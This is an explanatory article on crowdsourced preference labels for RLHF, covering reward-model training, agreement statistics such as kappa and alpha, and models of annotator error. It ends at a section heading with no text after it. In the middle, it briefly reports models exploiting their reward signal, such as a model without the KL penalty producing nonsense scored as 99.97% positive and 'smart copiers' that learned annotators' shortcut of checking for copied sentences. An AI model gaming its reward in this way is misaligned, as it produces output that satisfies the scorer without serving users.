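# Annotator agreement in crowdsourced preference data, and what more accurate labels cost

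## How crowdsourced comparisons become reward training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgments of their answers. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write down a test for a good answer, such as summarizing a text or explaining an idea. They pay people, called annotators, to compare two answers to the same prompt. Each prompt with its two answers is called a comparison, or pair. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the annotators' choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

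Annotators compare answers instead of writing them because, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. But two annotators who see the same pair often choose differently, and the reward model is trained on both choices.

### One comparison from prompt to stored label

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts, in enough detail to follow a single pair of summaries. In one post, a vet's assistant complains that local fleas have become resistant to the usual treatments and that only the drug Comfortis still works, and worries about its side effects. A language model picks each next word partly at random, so the same post yields different summaries on different runs.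 Summary A wrongly lists Comfortis among the products that fleas resist. Summary B wrongly opens by claiming that nothing has worked, but it keeps the request for information about Comfortis. The annotator still has to choose between them, so a preference label records which answer was better than the other, and both may be bad.

Projects differ in how they let annotators answer. Stiennon and colleagues had them rate, on a 9-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Lambert describes a 5-point scale with a tie in the middle, and the 8-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which has no midpoint, so annotators must favor one answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed annotators four answers at once and asked for the best, to spread the time spent reading the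 prompt over more judgments. They had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but two good annotators would use the scale differently, scores could bunch around 7 and 8, and everyone's scores drifted as the model changed.

For OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Those 36 pairs are cheap to collect, but they all come from one person reading one prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs into the dataset as separate observations, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they switched to processing all pairs from a prompt together.

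Most of the detail in annotators' judgments is lost before training. According to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF, nearly everyone reduces each judgment to a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one. The record is the same whether an annotator slightly prefers summary B or finds summary A hopeless, and a tie leaves no usable record. For Llama 2, Meta tried to keep the strength of preference by requiring a larger score gap between the two answers when the annotator's judgment was emphatic. It dropped the idea for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank at scale, according to Lambert's *Lecture 2*.

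### From labels to scores

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. A prompt and an answer go in, and a score r comes out. What connects scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

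The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores summary B of the flea post at 1.4 and summary A at 0.4. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the formula predicts that annotators will choose B 73% of the time and A 27%. Scores of 101.4 and 100.4 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their data had an average score of 0. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

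Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible under the formula. For each label the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

with the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the chosen answer already has the higher score and grows quickly when it has the lower one:

| Score lead of B over A | Predicted share choosing B | Loss if the label favours B | Loss if the label favours A |
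|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If 100 annotators judge the flea pair and 73 prefer B, the average loss is 0.69 when the model gives B no lead, 0.58 at a lead of 1, and 0.86 at a lead of 3. The loss is lowest when the predicted share preferring B equals the actual share, which happens at a lead of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Disagreement among annotators therefore produces a narrow score gap. If all 100 had preferred B, the loss would have no minimum and would keep falling as the gap widened.

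In practice, the reward model is usually trained on one label for the flea pair, not 100. That label favours either A or B outright, so the model can learn a moderate gap between them only from annotators' choices on similar pairs.

### Training the final model against the score

Annotators do no further work once the reward model is ready. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, or proximal policy optimization, in all three OpenAI papers) adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Stiennon and colleagues repeated this for a million answers, many more than the 64,832 comparisons in their published dataset.

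A reward model is only trustworthy on text that resembles what annotators saw, so developers subtract a penalty for straying:

R = r(answer) − β × log[p_new(answer) / p_old(answer)]

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, p_old is the answer's probability before this training began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 for their main runs. At that setting, an answer that training has made 100 times more probable loses 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23 points. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty, using an automatic sentiment classifier in place of human judgments. The model produced strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", which the classifier scored as 99.97% positive.

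The method works. Annotators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. But the final model also learns the annotators' habits. Ziegler and colleagues trained models on 60,000 summary labels and got what they called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source. They suspected that some annotators had checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the annotators' shortcut shaped the score, and training on that score taught the models to copy.

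### How Stiennon and colleagues collected their labels

The 2020 summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues was partly a response to those copying models. Ziegler and colleagues had sent their questions to the data company Scale AI, which returned answers quickly while training ran. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected answers in large batches, retrained between batches, and stayed in close contact with the annotators.

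The researchers first judged many pairs of summaries themselves and hired a few annotators to do the same. They discussed the disagreements with these annotators before drafting instructions for a larger group. The instructions list six qualities of a summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. In them, the researchers also told annotators that there is no hard rule for trading one quality against another, and that they would learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

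New annotators came from the freelancing platform Upwork and from two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge. They went through paid training on a shared set of summary pairs, and for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on.

In the main phase, annotators first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, then judged the pair on a 9-point scale. Writing these interpretations first brought out ambiguities that are hard to notice once one knows the story. Most pairs went to a single annotator, because the researchers wanted as many labelled pairs as possible for their money. However, about 10–20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool. This pool made it possible to measure agreement between annotators, since otherwise no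 two would have judged the same pair. The researchers used the agreement rates as a crude measure of quality and showed annotators the pairs on which they had disagreed. Ziegler and colleagues had instead measured agreement by having five different annotators label 5% of their queries, which accounted for about a fifth of all labels.

The researchers also kept labelling some pairs themselves, ran a chat room and office hours, and dismissed the weakest annotators. To detect any gradual shift in standards, they included comparisons between an early model's summary and a human-written one in most batches, and tracked how often annotators preferred each. These rates stayed roughly constant.

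All this makes the labels more uniform by bringing them closer to the researchers' own judgments. Stiennon and colleagues define the task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired, coached and dismissed people by that standard. A high agreement rate at the end is partly a result of this selection, so it is weaker evidence that people outside the project would have agreed.

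### Three rates under one name

Papers in this field report three kinds of "agreement" between people. In each case, percentage agreement is the share of comparisons on which two independent judgments match.

Agreement between two annotators measures how consistent the workforce is. It rises when annotators understand the task in the same way, but also when they share a bad shortcut. Agreement between an annotator and a researcher shows whether annotators are doing the task the researchers intended. Agreement between two researchers shows how settled the answers are among the people who wrote the instructions, which gives a rough idea of how much agreement to expect from anyone else.

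In the main measurements by Stiennon and colleagues, all three agreement rates fell between 72% and 77%, so mixing them up would make little difference. The distinction matters more in Ziegler and colleagues' data, where the main text and appendix conflict. The main text gives the authors' rate of agreement with annotators as 38% for sentiment and 46% for summaries. The appendix gives those two figures as the rates between annotators, and lists the authors' agreement with annotators as 44% for sentiment and 38% for summaries. Random guessing among the four answers would give 25%. If the appendix is right, annotators agreed with each other about summaries more often than they agreed with the authors, as one would expect if they shared a shortcut such as checking for copied sentences. However, the authors had labelled only 100 sampled queries, so the difference could be chance.

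Ouyang and colleagues call their agreement rates "quite high" and compare the figure for pairs of annotators, about 73%, with the figure for pairs of researchers in the summarisation project. Annotators in that project could have agreed at a different rate from the researchers, but their figure was 72%, so the conclusion holds.

Researchers also choose which comparisons to count. Stiennon and colleagues excluded every pair on which either person was indifferent, and they ignored how confident people were. The excluded pairs were presumably among the hardest, so including them in some form might well have lowered the agreement rate.

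### Who does the comparing in 2026

The early OpenAI projects used small groups of freelancers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. Of the 21 annotators who answered a survey for Stiennon and colleagues, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Most had a university degree, though none was hired for expertise in a particular subject.

A large part of this work now goes to people with professional expertise. The news site Bianet lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the platforms that recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to write prompts and grade answers. Mercor alone hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an account by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, in which cardiologists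 devise difficult cardiac cases, review the reports that an AI system writes about them and rank its answers. Outlier also recruits for general work in Tagalog and Swahili, at much lower pay than specialists receive.

Annotators' work is also changing. A feature on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes Mercor contractors who write an ideal answer to a question and then a detailed list of criteria for what makes an answer good. Comparisons are still used.

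When annotators are specialists, the agreement rate between researchers and annotators becomes less useful than the other two rates. If a machine learning researcher and a cardiologist disagree about a cardiac report, the researcher is the worse judge, so their agreement rate can no longer be used to check whether the cardiologist is annotating properly. The natural check is a second cardiologist. It is hard to find out how often AI companies pay for one because, Lambert writes, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

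## What percentage agreement measures and what it implies about label errors

Two annotators in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project agreed on about 72% of pairs. Percentage agreement compares labels only with each other, not with a correct answer, so this figure doesn't mean that 72% of the labels were right or that 28% were wrong. Estimating the error rate requires an assumption about why annotators disagree. The estimate is 17% under one reasonable assumption and zero under another.

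### Counting matches and ties

Suppose two annotators judge the same ten comparisons and may call a tie:

| Pair | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | yes |
| 2 | B | B | yes |
| 3 | A | B | no |
| 4 | A | A | yes |
| 5 | B | B | yes |
| 6 | tie | A | no |
| 7 | B | B | yes |
| 8 | A | tie | no |
| 9 | tie | tie | yes |
| 10 | B | A | no |

Percentage agreement for the same judgments depends on how ties are counted. The two annotators match on six of the ten pairs, so agreement is 60% if a tie counts as an answer like any other. Pairs 6, 8 and 9 contain at least one tie. Without them, five of the remaining seven pairs match and agreement is 71%. Keeping all ten pairs and giving half a point when only one annotator calls a tie makes it 70%.

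Published figures change by even more. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports 63% agreement between people with ties counted and 81% with ties left out on MT-bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. The counts printed beside those rates fall from 721 to 479. If these are the numbers of judgments compared, people agreed on only about 27% of the judgments that were dropped. Leaving out ties removes the comparisons on which people are least likely to agree, so the higher figure describes an easier set of pairs.

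When judgments come as scores, researchers also decide how close two scores must be to count as a tie. *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025) used GPT-4o to score answers from 1 to 10 on SeaBench, a test in Southeast Asian languages, and treated scores within one point of each other as a tie. GPT-4o agreed with people 64.9% of the time with ties included and 91.3% with ties excluded.

### Correcting for chance

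Two people who never read the answers will still match sometimes. With two options shown in random order they match half the time, with three equally likely options a third of the time, and with four a quarter. Kappa removes this head start:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when annotators match no more often than chance and 1 when they always match. The 73% agreement in Ouyang and colleagues' project gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four answers, and two of the authors picked the same one about 60% of the time. Chance agreement with four answers is only 25%, so their kappa is nearly the same, (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47. For the paid annotators on the same tasks, the appendix's 38% and 46% give kappas of only 0.17 and 0.28.

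Papers use several versions of this statistic, which differ mainly in how they calculate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa is for two particular annotators and uses how often each one picks each answer. If one picks the first-shown answer 60% of the time and the other 40%, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Fleiss's kappa pools everyone's labels first, which here gives an even split and chance agreement of 0.50. It handles any number of annotators, and different people may label different pairs, as long as every pair gets the same number of labels. At 70% observed agreement, Cohen's kappa is 0.42 and Fleiss's is 0.40. Oddly, Cohen's kappa is higher for annotators with opposite leanings than for those with the same leaning, even when observed agreement is the same. If both annotators had picked the first-shown answer 60% of the time, it would have been only 0.38.

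Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is a rearranged kappa that allows for missing labels and corrects for small samples. It can also weight disagreements by their size, so that "much better" against "slightly better" counts less than a disagreement about which answer is better. On the seven untied pairs in the table, Cohen's and Fleiss's kappa are both 0.42 and alpha is 0.46. With thousands of pairs in random order and no ties, all three are about 2a − 1, where a is the percentage agreement written as a fraction.

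How researchers treat ties usually matters more than which version of the agreement statistic they use. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports 82.7% raw agreement between people on MT-bench but an alpha of only 0.478, and attributes the difference to chance agreement. But correcting for chance with two options would only lower 82.7% to 0.65. The alpha was probably calculated with ties included and the raw figure without them. *SeaExam and SeaBench* quotes human agreement on MT-bench as 65% with ties, which gives a kappa of 0.475 at a chance rate of one third, close to the reported alpha.

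### When one label dominates

Kappa can be low even when annotators nearly always match. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, had four AI models label answers to legal questions. Among other things, the models labelled whether the retrieved legal text supported each answer (faithfulness) and whether the answer reached the correct conclusion. The raters were AI models, but the arithmetic is the same for people:

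| What the models labelled | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.38 |
| Correctness | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.77 |

About 86% of the answers received the label "fully supported". Raters who assigned labels at random at those rates would agree three times in four, so agreement could exceed chance by only 25 percentage points. The models' agreement exceeded it by fewer than 10.

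Based on the raw agreement rate, swapping one rater for another would leave about five in six faithfulness labels unchanged. But the raters were poor at picking out the same unsupported answers. Based on the kappa, they disagreed 62% as often as they would have by chance. Which figure matters depends on what the labels are for. Franzone and colleagues used their labels to build preference pairs, so they rebuilt the pairs from the other models' labels. Of 1,220 pairs, 91.7% kept their direction and only 1.2% reversed. The low kappa did little harm, partly because faithfulness decided only 169 of the pairs.

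Preference labels mostly avoid this problem because random order keeps "first" and "second" close to 50% each. The problem returns if researchers record which model won instead of which position. Suppose a strong model beats a weak one in 90% of comparisons. Two annotators who each pick the strong model 90% of the time, without reading the answers, will match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of comparisons. If the same votes are recorded by position, chance agreement is 50%. At 85% raw agreement, kappa would therefore be 0.70 by position and 0.17 by model. Kappa by position tests whether annotators agree about the answers at all. To get a high kappa by model, they must also agree on the exceptions, where the weak model did better.

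### How precise an agreement rate is

Researchers often measure agreement on a few hundred shared pairs. The 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[a(1 − a) / n]

where n is the number of pairs. For 73% on 200 pairs this is 1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 / 200), or about 6 points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 79%, and kappa anywhere from 0.34 to 0.58. Cutting the margin to 2 points takes about 2,000 pairs.

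The formula treats every comparison between annotators as independent. But five annotators who label one pair give ten comparisons, and an unusually hard pair is hard in all ten, so the formula makes the result look more precise than it is. A reported margin may also be narrower than a 95% margin. Ziegler and colleagues report that they agreed with annotators 44 ± 5% of the time on sentiment, based on 100 queries. Since √(0.44 × 0.56 / 100) is 5 points, their margin looks like one standard error, and the 95% margin would be almost 10 points.

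### If every pair has one right answer

The simplest way to get from agreement to errors is the fixed-answer model. Each pair has one right answer, every annotator finds it with the same probability p, and annotators err independently. Two annotators match when both are right or both are wrong:

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for accuracy gives

p = [1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2

For 72% agreement, 2a − 1 is 0.44, its square root is 0.66, and p is 0.83, so 17% of labels are wrong. This is less than the 28% disagreement rate because each disagreement contains one right label and one wrong one. In another 3% of pairs, both annotators are wrong, which counts as agreement.

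| Agreement between two annotators | Accuracy of each under the fixed-answer model |
|---|---|
| 60% | 72% |
| 72% | 83% |
| 77% | 87% |
| 81% | 89% |
| 90% | 95% |

The equation has a second solution, p = 0.17, because annotators who are wrong 83% of the time agree with each other as often as annotators who are right 83% of the time. Choosing p = 0.83 therefore requires assuming that annotators do better than guessing.

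The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally difficult, which they clearly aren't. Suppose 44% of pairs are so easy that everyone is right and 56% are so hard that everyone guesses. Agreement is 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 72%, as before. Accuracy is now also 72%, because annotators get all the easy pairs and half the hard ones right. If annotators do at least as well as guessing on every pair, 72% agreement is consistent with any average accuracy from 72% to 83%, the figure the formula gives.

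A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. An annotator who is 83% accurate would match a perfect judge 83% of the time, but would match another equally accurate annotator only 72% of the time. On the untied MT-bench comparisons, GPT-4 matched people 85% of the time and people matched each other 81% of the time. Under the fixed-answer model, these rates would occur if people were 89% accurate and GPT-4 about 94%. They could also occur if GPT-4 made some of the same mistakes as people.

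### The same agreement with no errors

Many comparisons have no single right answer. One reader wants a short summary of the flea post and another wants the detail about side effects. In the vote-share model a pair has only a vote share s, the fraction of the population who would prefer the first answer, and each label is a random draw from that population. Two random annotators match with probability

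a = s² + (1 − s)²

| Vote share | Agreement on that pair | Score gap in the Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 0 |
| 60/40 | 52% | 0.41 |
| 70/30 | 58% | 0.85 |
| 80/20 | 68% | 1.39 |
| 90/10 | 82% | 2.20 |
| 95/5 | 91% | 2.94 |

Unless the vote is unanimous or evenly split, the agreement rate is closer to 50% than the vote share is. If four people in five prefer the same answer, two people drawn at random still disagree about a third of the time. The two figures are easy to confuse, but a pair on which 73% of people prefer summary B has an agreement rate of only 61%.

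An overall agreement rate of 72% could mean that annotators split 83/17 on every pair, or that they split 90/10 on two thirds of pairs and 60/40 on the other third, since ⅔ × 82% + ⅓ × 52% = 72%. In both cases no label is wrong, because each one correctly records what one person preferred.

When each response pair has only a few labels, the choice of formula also affects the measured disagreement. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) lists several measures for single items, including Gini impurity (the chance that two random labels differ) and pairwise disagreement (the fraction of annotator pairs who differ). Suppose five annotators split 3–2. Six of the ten possible annotator pairs disagree, so pairwise disagreement is 60%. The usual Gini formula gives 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 48%, because it allows the same annotator to be drawn twice. With hundreds of votes, the two measures converge.

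The fixed-answer and vote-share formulas are the same, with p in one and s in the other, so even a precise agreement rate cannot show which model is right. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar split between objective and subjective ground truth. A tumour is either present or not, whereas a joke can be funny to some people and not to others. Some tasks can be seen either way. A content platform may hold that its policy settles whether a post is dehumanizing, and that disagreement among moderators only means the case is hard. Or it may hold that a post is somewhat dehumanizing if 60% of moderators say so and very dehumanizing if 90% do.

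Some labels fit neither model well. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators sometimes have no underlying preference and choose only because someone asked them to. Those labels look the same as guesses on a very hard pair or votes from an evenly divided population.

### Evidence that can separate error from taste

Collecting many votes on each pair helps a little, because it shows how disagreement is spread across pairs. If annotators are 83% accurate on every pair, ten votes will be unanimous on about 16% of pairs and split 5–5 on about 1%. If 44% of pairs are obvious and the rest are coin flips, ten votes will be unanimous on about 44% and split 5–5 on about 14%. Agreement is 72% in both cases, so two votes per pair can't distinguish them. But even ten votes don't show whether a 5–5 split comes from a hard question or a difference in taste.

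Asking the same person twice gets closer to the answer. If disagreement came only from random slips, people would contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. If it came only from settled differences in taste, they would repeat their own choices almost every time. Let r be the rate at which people match their own earlier choice and v the rate at which two people's settled views match. If slips are random and equally common for everyone,

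2v − 1 = (2a − 1) / (2r − 1)

When annotators agree with each other 72% of the time and with themselves 90% of the time, this gives 0.44 / 0.80 = 0.55, so v is about 78%. Perfect care would raise agreement between these annotators by only about 6 points.

Few projects report how often people repeat their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, where one answer drew on stored personal information and the other did not. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much" better and 59% where they had said "slightly", but these rates rest on only 46 and 29 comparisons, so chance could explain the gap. Because participants were compared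 only with themselves, the results show that people's own choices clearly vary from one day to another. The 68% isn't directly comparable with the 72% agreement between different people in the summarisation project, because returning participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as a mismatch.

Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were much more consistent. When they rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the two answers swapped, their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. But they were rating how similar two answers were, which is probably easier to do consistently than saying which is better.

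A cheaper check looks for circular choices. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes this check because it fits into a single session without repeating a question. It also notes that an honest annotator can fail, for example by judging two pairs of sentences on grammar and the third on fluency. The test also distinguishes poorly between guessing and accurate labeling. Someone who guesses on all three pairs produces a circle 25% of the time, and an annotator with 83% accuracy does so 14% of the time. The test cannot be used on rankings like those Ouyang and colleagues collected, because a ranking cannot contain a circle.

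An annotator who always picks the longer answer never contradicts themselves and never chooses in a circle, so they pass both checks even when their choices are wrong. To catch this, developers need questions with known answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical answers, and annotators gave them the top similarity score in 46 of 48 cases, which shows they were paying attention. In Ziegler and colleagues' project, Scale AI mixed in questions on which several trusted annotators had agreed, kept a running estimate of each freelancer's performance on them, and removed freelancers who did badly. But such questions tend to be easy, and their "known" answers are themselves based on agreement. A better test is a pair whose correct choice doesn't depend on annotators' opinions, such as one with a factual error planted in the longer, more fluent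 answer.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Even without known answers, agreement rates can show which annotators are more accurate if at least three people label the same pairs and the fixed-answer model holds. For annotators 1 and 2 with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the formula for agreement becomes

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Two annotators give one equation with two unknowns. Three annotators give three equations with three unknowns, which can be solved.

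*Chatbot Arena* (2024) has suitable numbers. Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, and its developers had two experts judge some of the same comparisons. When GPT-4-Turbo faced Llama-2-13B, users agreed with Expert 1 on 72.8% of comparisons and with Expert 2 on 77.8%, and the experts agreed with each other on 89.8%. Doubling these rates and subtracting 1 gives 0.456, 0.556 and 0.796. For users, then,

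(2p − 1)² = 0.456 × 0.556 / 0.796 = 0.32

so p is about 78%. The same calculation gives 90% for Expert 1 and 99% for Expert 2. This fits the developers' own explanation, which is that the gap comes mostly from users making mistakes or missing factual errors. But the sample had at most 160 comparisons, so each agreement rate could be off by 5 points or more. The experts also get their high scores largely because they agree with each other.

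Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a general method for patient records, where the recorded answers contain errors and the true answers aren't available. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, which is a table of how likely they are to give each label when each answer is right. With two options, the table reduces to two numbers per annotator, their accuracy when the first answer is better and when the second is, so the method can detect a habit of favouring whichever answer comes first. With four options, each annotator has 12 numbers. The version with one accuracy per annotator is known as the one-coin model (*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, 2014). The fixed-answer model is its simplest case, in which everyone has the same accuracy.

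The method finds the right answers and the annotators' accuracies together, by going back and forth between them:

1. Start with a guess at the right answer to each pair, such as the one most annotators chose.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy by how often their labels match the current guesses.
3. Use those accuracies to work out how probable each answer is on every pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting uncertain answers in proportion to their probability, until the numbers stop changing.

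Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

P(A is right | labels) ∝ P(A is right) × the product, over annotators, of P(their label | A is right)

Suppose an annotator with 90% accuracy chooses A, and two with 60% accuracy choose B. If A and B started out equally likely, A gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and B gets 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A is therefore right with probability 0.144 / 0.180 = 80%, even though two of the three annotators chose B. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when several annotators label the same items and make different kinds of errors.

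The method needs pairs labeled by more than one annotator, and preference datasets have few of them. Most pairs in Stiennon and colleagues' project had only one label, and such pairs add nothing to anyone's accuracy estimate. Even when annotators label the same pairs, the data may not determine a single solution. In 1979, nobody knew when the data would do so, according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021). Researchers later proved that the data do determine a single solution for the one-coin model with two options, but one proof required every annotator to label every item. Another group of methods estimates full confusion matrices from how often three annotators' labels coincide. These methods need a large number of responses, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019).

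Dawid and Skene's model also leaves out difficulty. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the model assumes each annotator behaves the same way throughout, and that an item affects their response only through its true label. An annotator who gets tired violates this assumption, as does one who judges essays well but code badly. A later model called GLAD gives each annotator an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets the probability of a correct label at 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)). An annotator with ability 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 and 55% of the time when β is 0.1. This is more realistic, but according to the 2021 paper on co-occurrence imputation, it is unclear whether the parameters of such models can be determined from data.

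The method fails most seriously when there is no right answer. Suppose ten annotators compare a series of short answers with long ones, and seven always prefer the short answer while three always prefer the long one. Starting from the majority's choices, the method marks the short answer as correct every time and estimates that the seven are 100% accurate and the three are 0% accurate. It treats a consistent difference in taste as error, and the 70/30 split disappears from the results.

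### When annotators share a bias

The fixed-answer model, including Dawid and Skene's method, assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the key assumption. In practice, annotators get the same instructions, see the same screen and learn the same shortcuts, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that on some pairs both annotators use the same shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, and the shortcut is right half the time. On the other pairs, they judge independently and are each right 83% of the time.

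| Pairs judged by the shortcut | Agreement | Actual accuracy | Accuracy inferred from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72% | 83% | 83% |
| 25% | 79% | 75% | 88% |
| 50% | 86% | 67% | 92% |

As more annotators use the shortcut, agreement rises even though accuracy falls, so the formula wrongly indicates an improvement. Dawid and Skene's method fails in the same way, and would even rate a careful annotator who ignored the shortcut as less accurate for often disagreeing with the others. Ziegler and colleagues' summary labels may be an example. If the figures in their appendix are right, annotators matched each other on 46% of queries but matched the researchers on only 38%, and the researchers suspected that some annotators were mainly checking for copied sentences.

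To detect a bias that annotators share, their labels have to be compared with something outside the group, such as judgments from people trained separately, or known-answer questions that the bias would lead annotators to get wrong. Collecting more labels from the same people won't reveal it.

The same problem affects any model tested against human labels. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which 90% of the labels are correct and a classifier matches 90% of them. The classifier might be right every time and differ from the labels only where the labels are wrong. Or it might repeat all of the annotators' mistakes, add as many of its own, and be right only 80% of the time.

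## Why annotators disagree about which answer is better

Published agreement rates for preference labels run from 38% to 86%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions and the pairs, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing who judged what. Three newer projects add to OpenAI's early work. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had three students compare chatbot answers for a benchmark that tests reward models. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) obtained the individual labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of chatbot answers whose developers had released only combined labels. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement among five annotators of AI-generated videos.

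| Project | Who judged | Task | Ties | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 (history) | Two researchers | Best of four: sentiment / summaries | No tie option | 62% / 61% | 0.49 / 0.48 |
| Same | Two annotators | Same | Same | 38% / 46% | 0.17 / 0.28 |
| Same | Researcher and annotator | Same | Same | 44% / 38% | 0.25 / 0.17 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 (history) | Researcher and annotator | Better of two summaries | Left out | 77% | 0.54 |
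| Same | Two researchers | Same | Left out | 73% | 0.46 |
| Same | Two annotators | Same | Left out | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 (history) | Two screened annotators | Ranking of chatbot answers | Not stated with the rate | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Same | Two unscreened annotators | Same | Not stated with the rate | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | Three students | More helpful of two answers | Not allowed | 70% | 0.40 |
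| Same | Three students | More harmless of two answers | Not allowed | 86% | 0.72 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025: MultiPref | Four annotators | Better of two answers, and by how much | Counted | – | 0.27 (weighted) |
| Same: HelpSteer2 | Three to five annotators | Gap between two separate 1–5 scores | Counted | – | 0.39 (weighted) |
| Lian and colleagues, 2025 | Five annotators | Comparison of two videos | Probably counted | 54.7% | 0.35 |
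| Same | Five annotators | Pass or fail for one video | None possible | 77.3% | 0.49 |

The kappas through 2024 are calculated from the raw agreement rates, with chance agreement at 25% for four answers and 50% for two. The 2025 kappas are as published. A weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so it isn't comparable with the others. The figures for Ziegler and colleagues come from their appendix, which conflicts with the main text on how often the researchers agreed with annotators. The 70% and 86% from Zhou and colleagues are also uncertain, because with three annotators "agreement" can mean that all three chose the same answer. If all three agreed on 70% of pairs of answers, any two annotators would agree on 80% on average.

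Apart from the 86% for harmlessness, no newer rate in the table is above the 77.3% from 2022, even though chatbots have improved a lot since then. Better answers don't necessarily make comparisons easier, because both answers in a pair can improve together.

### When the two answers are close

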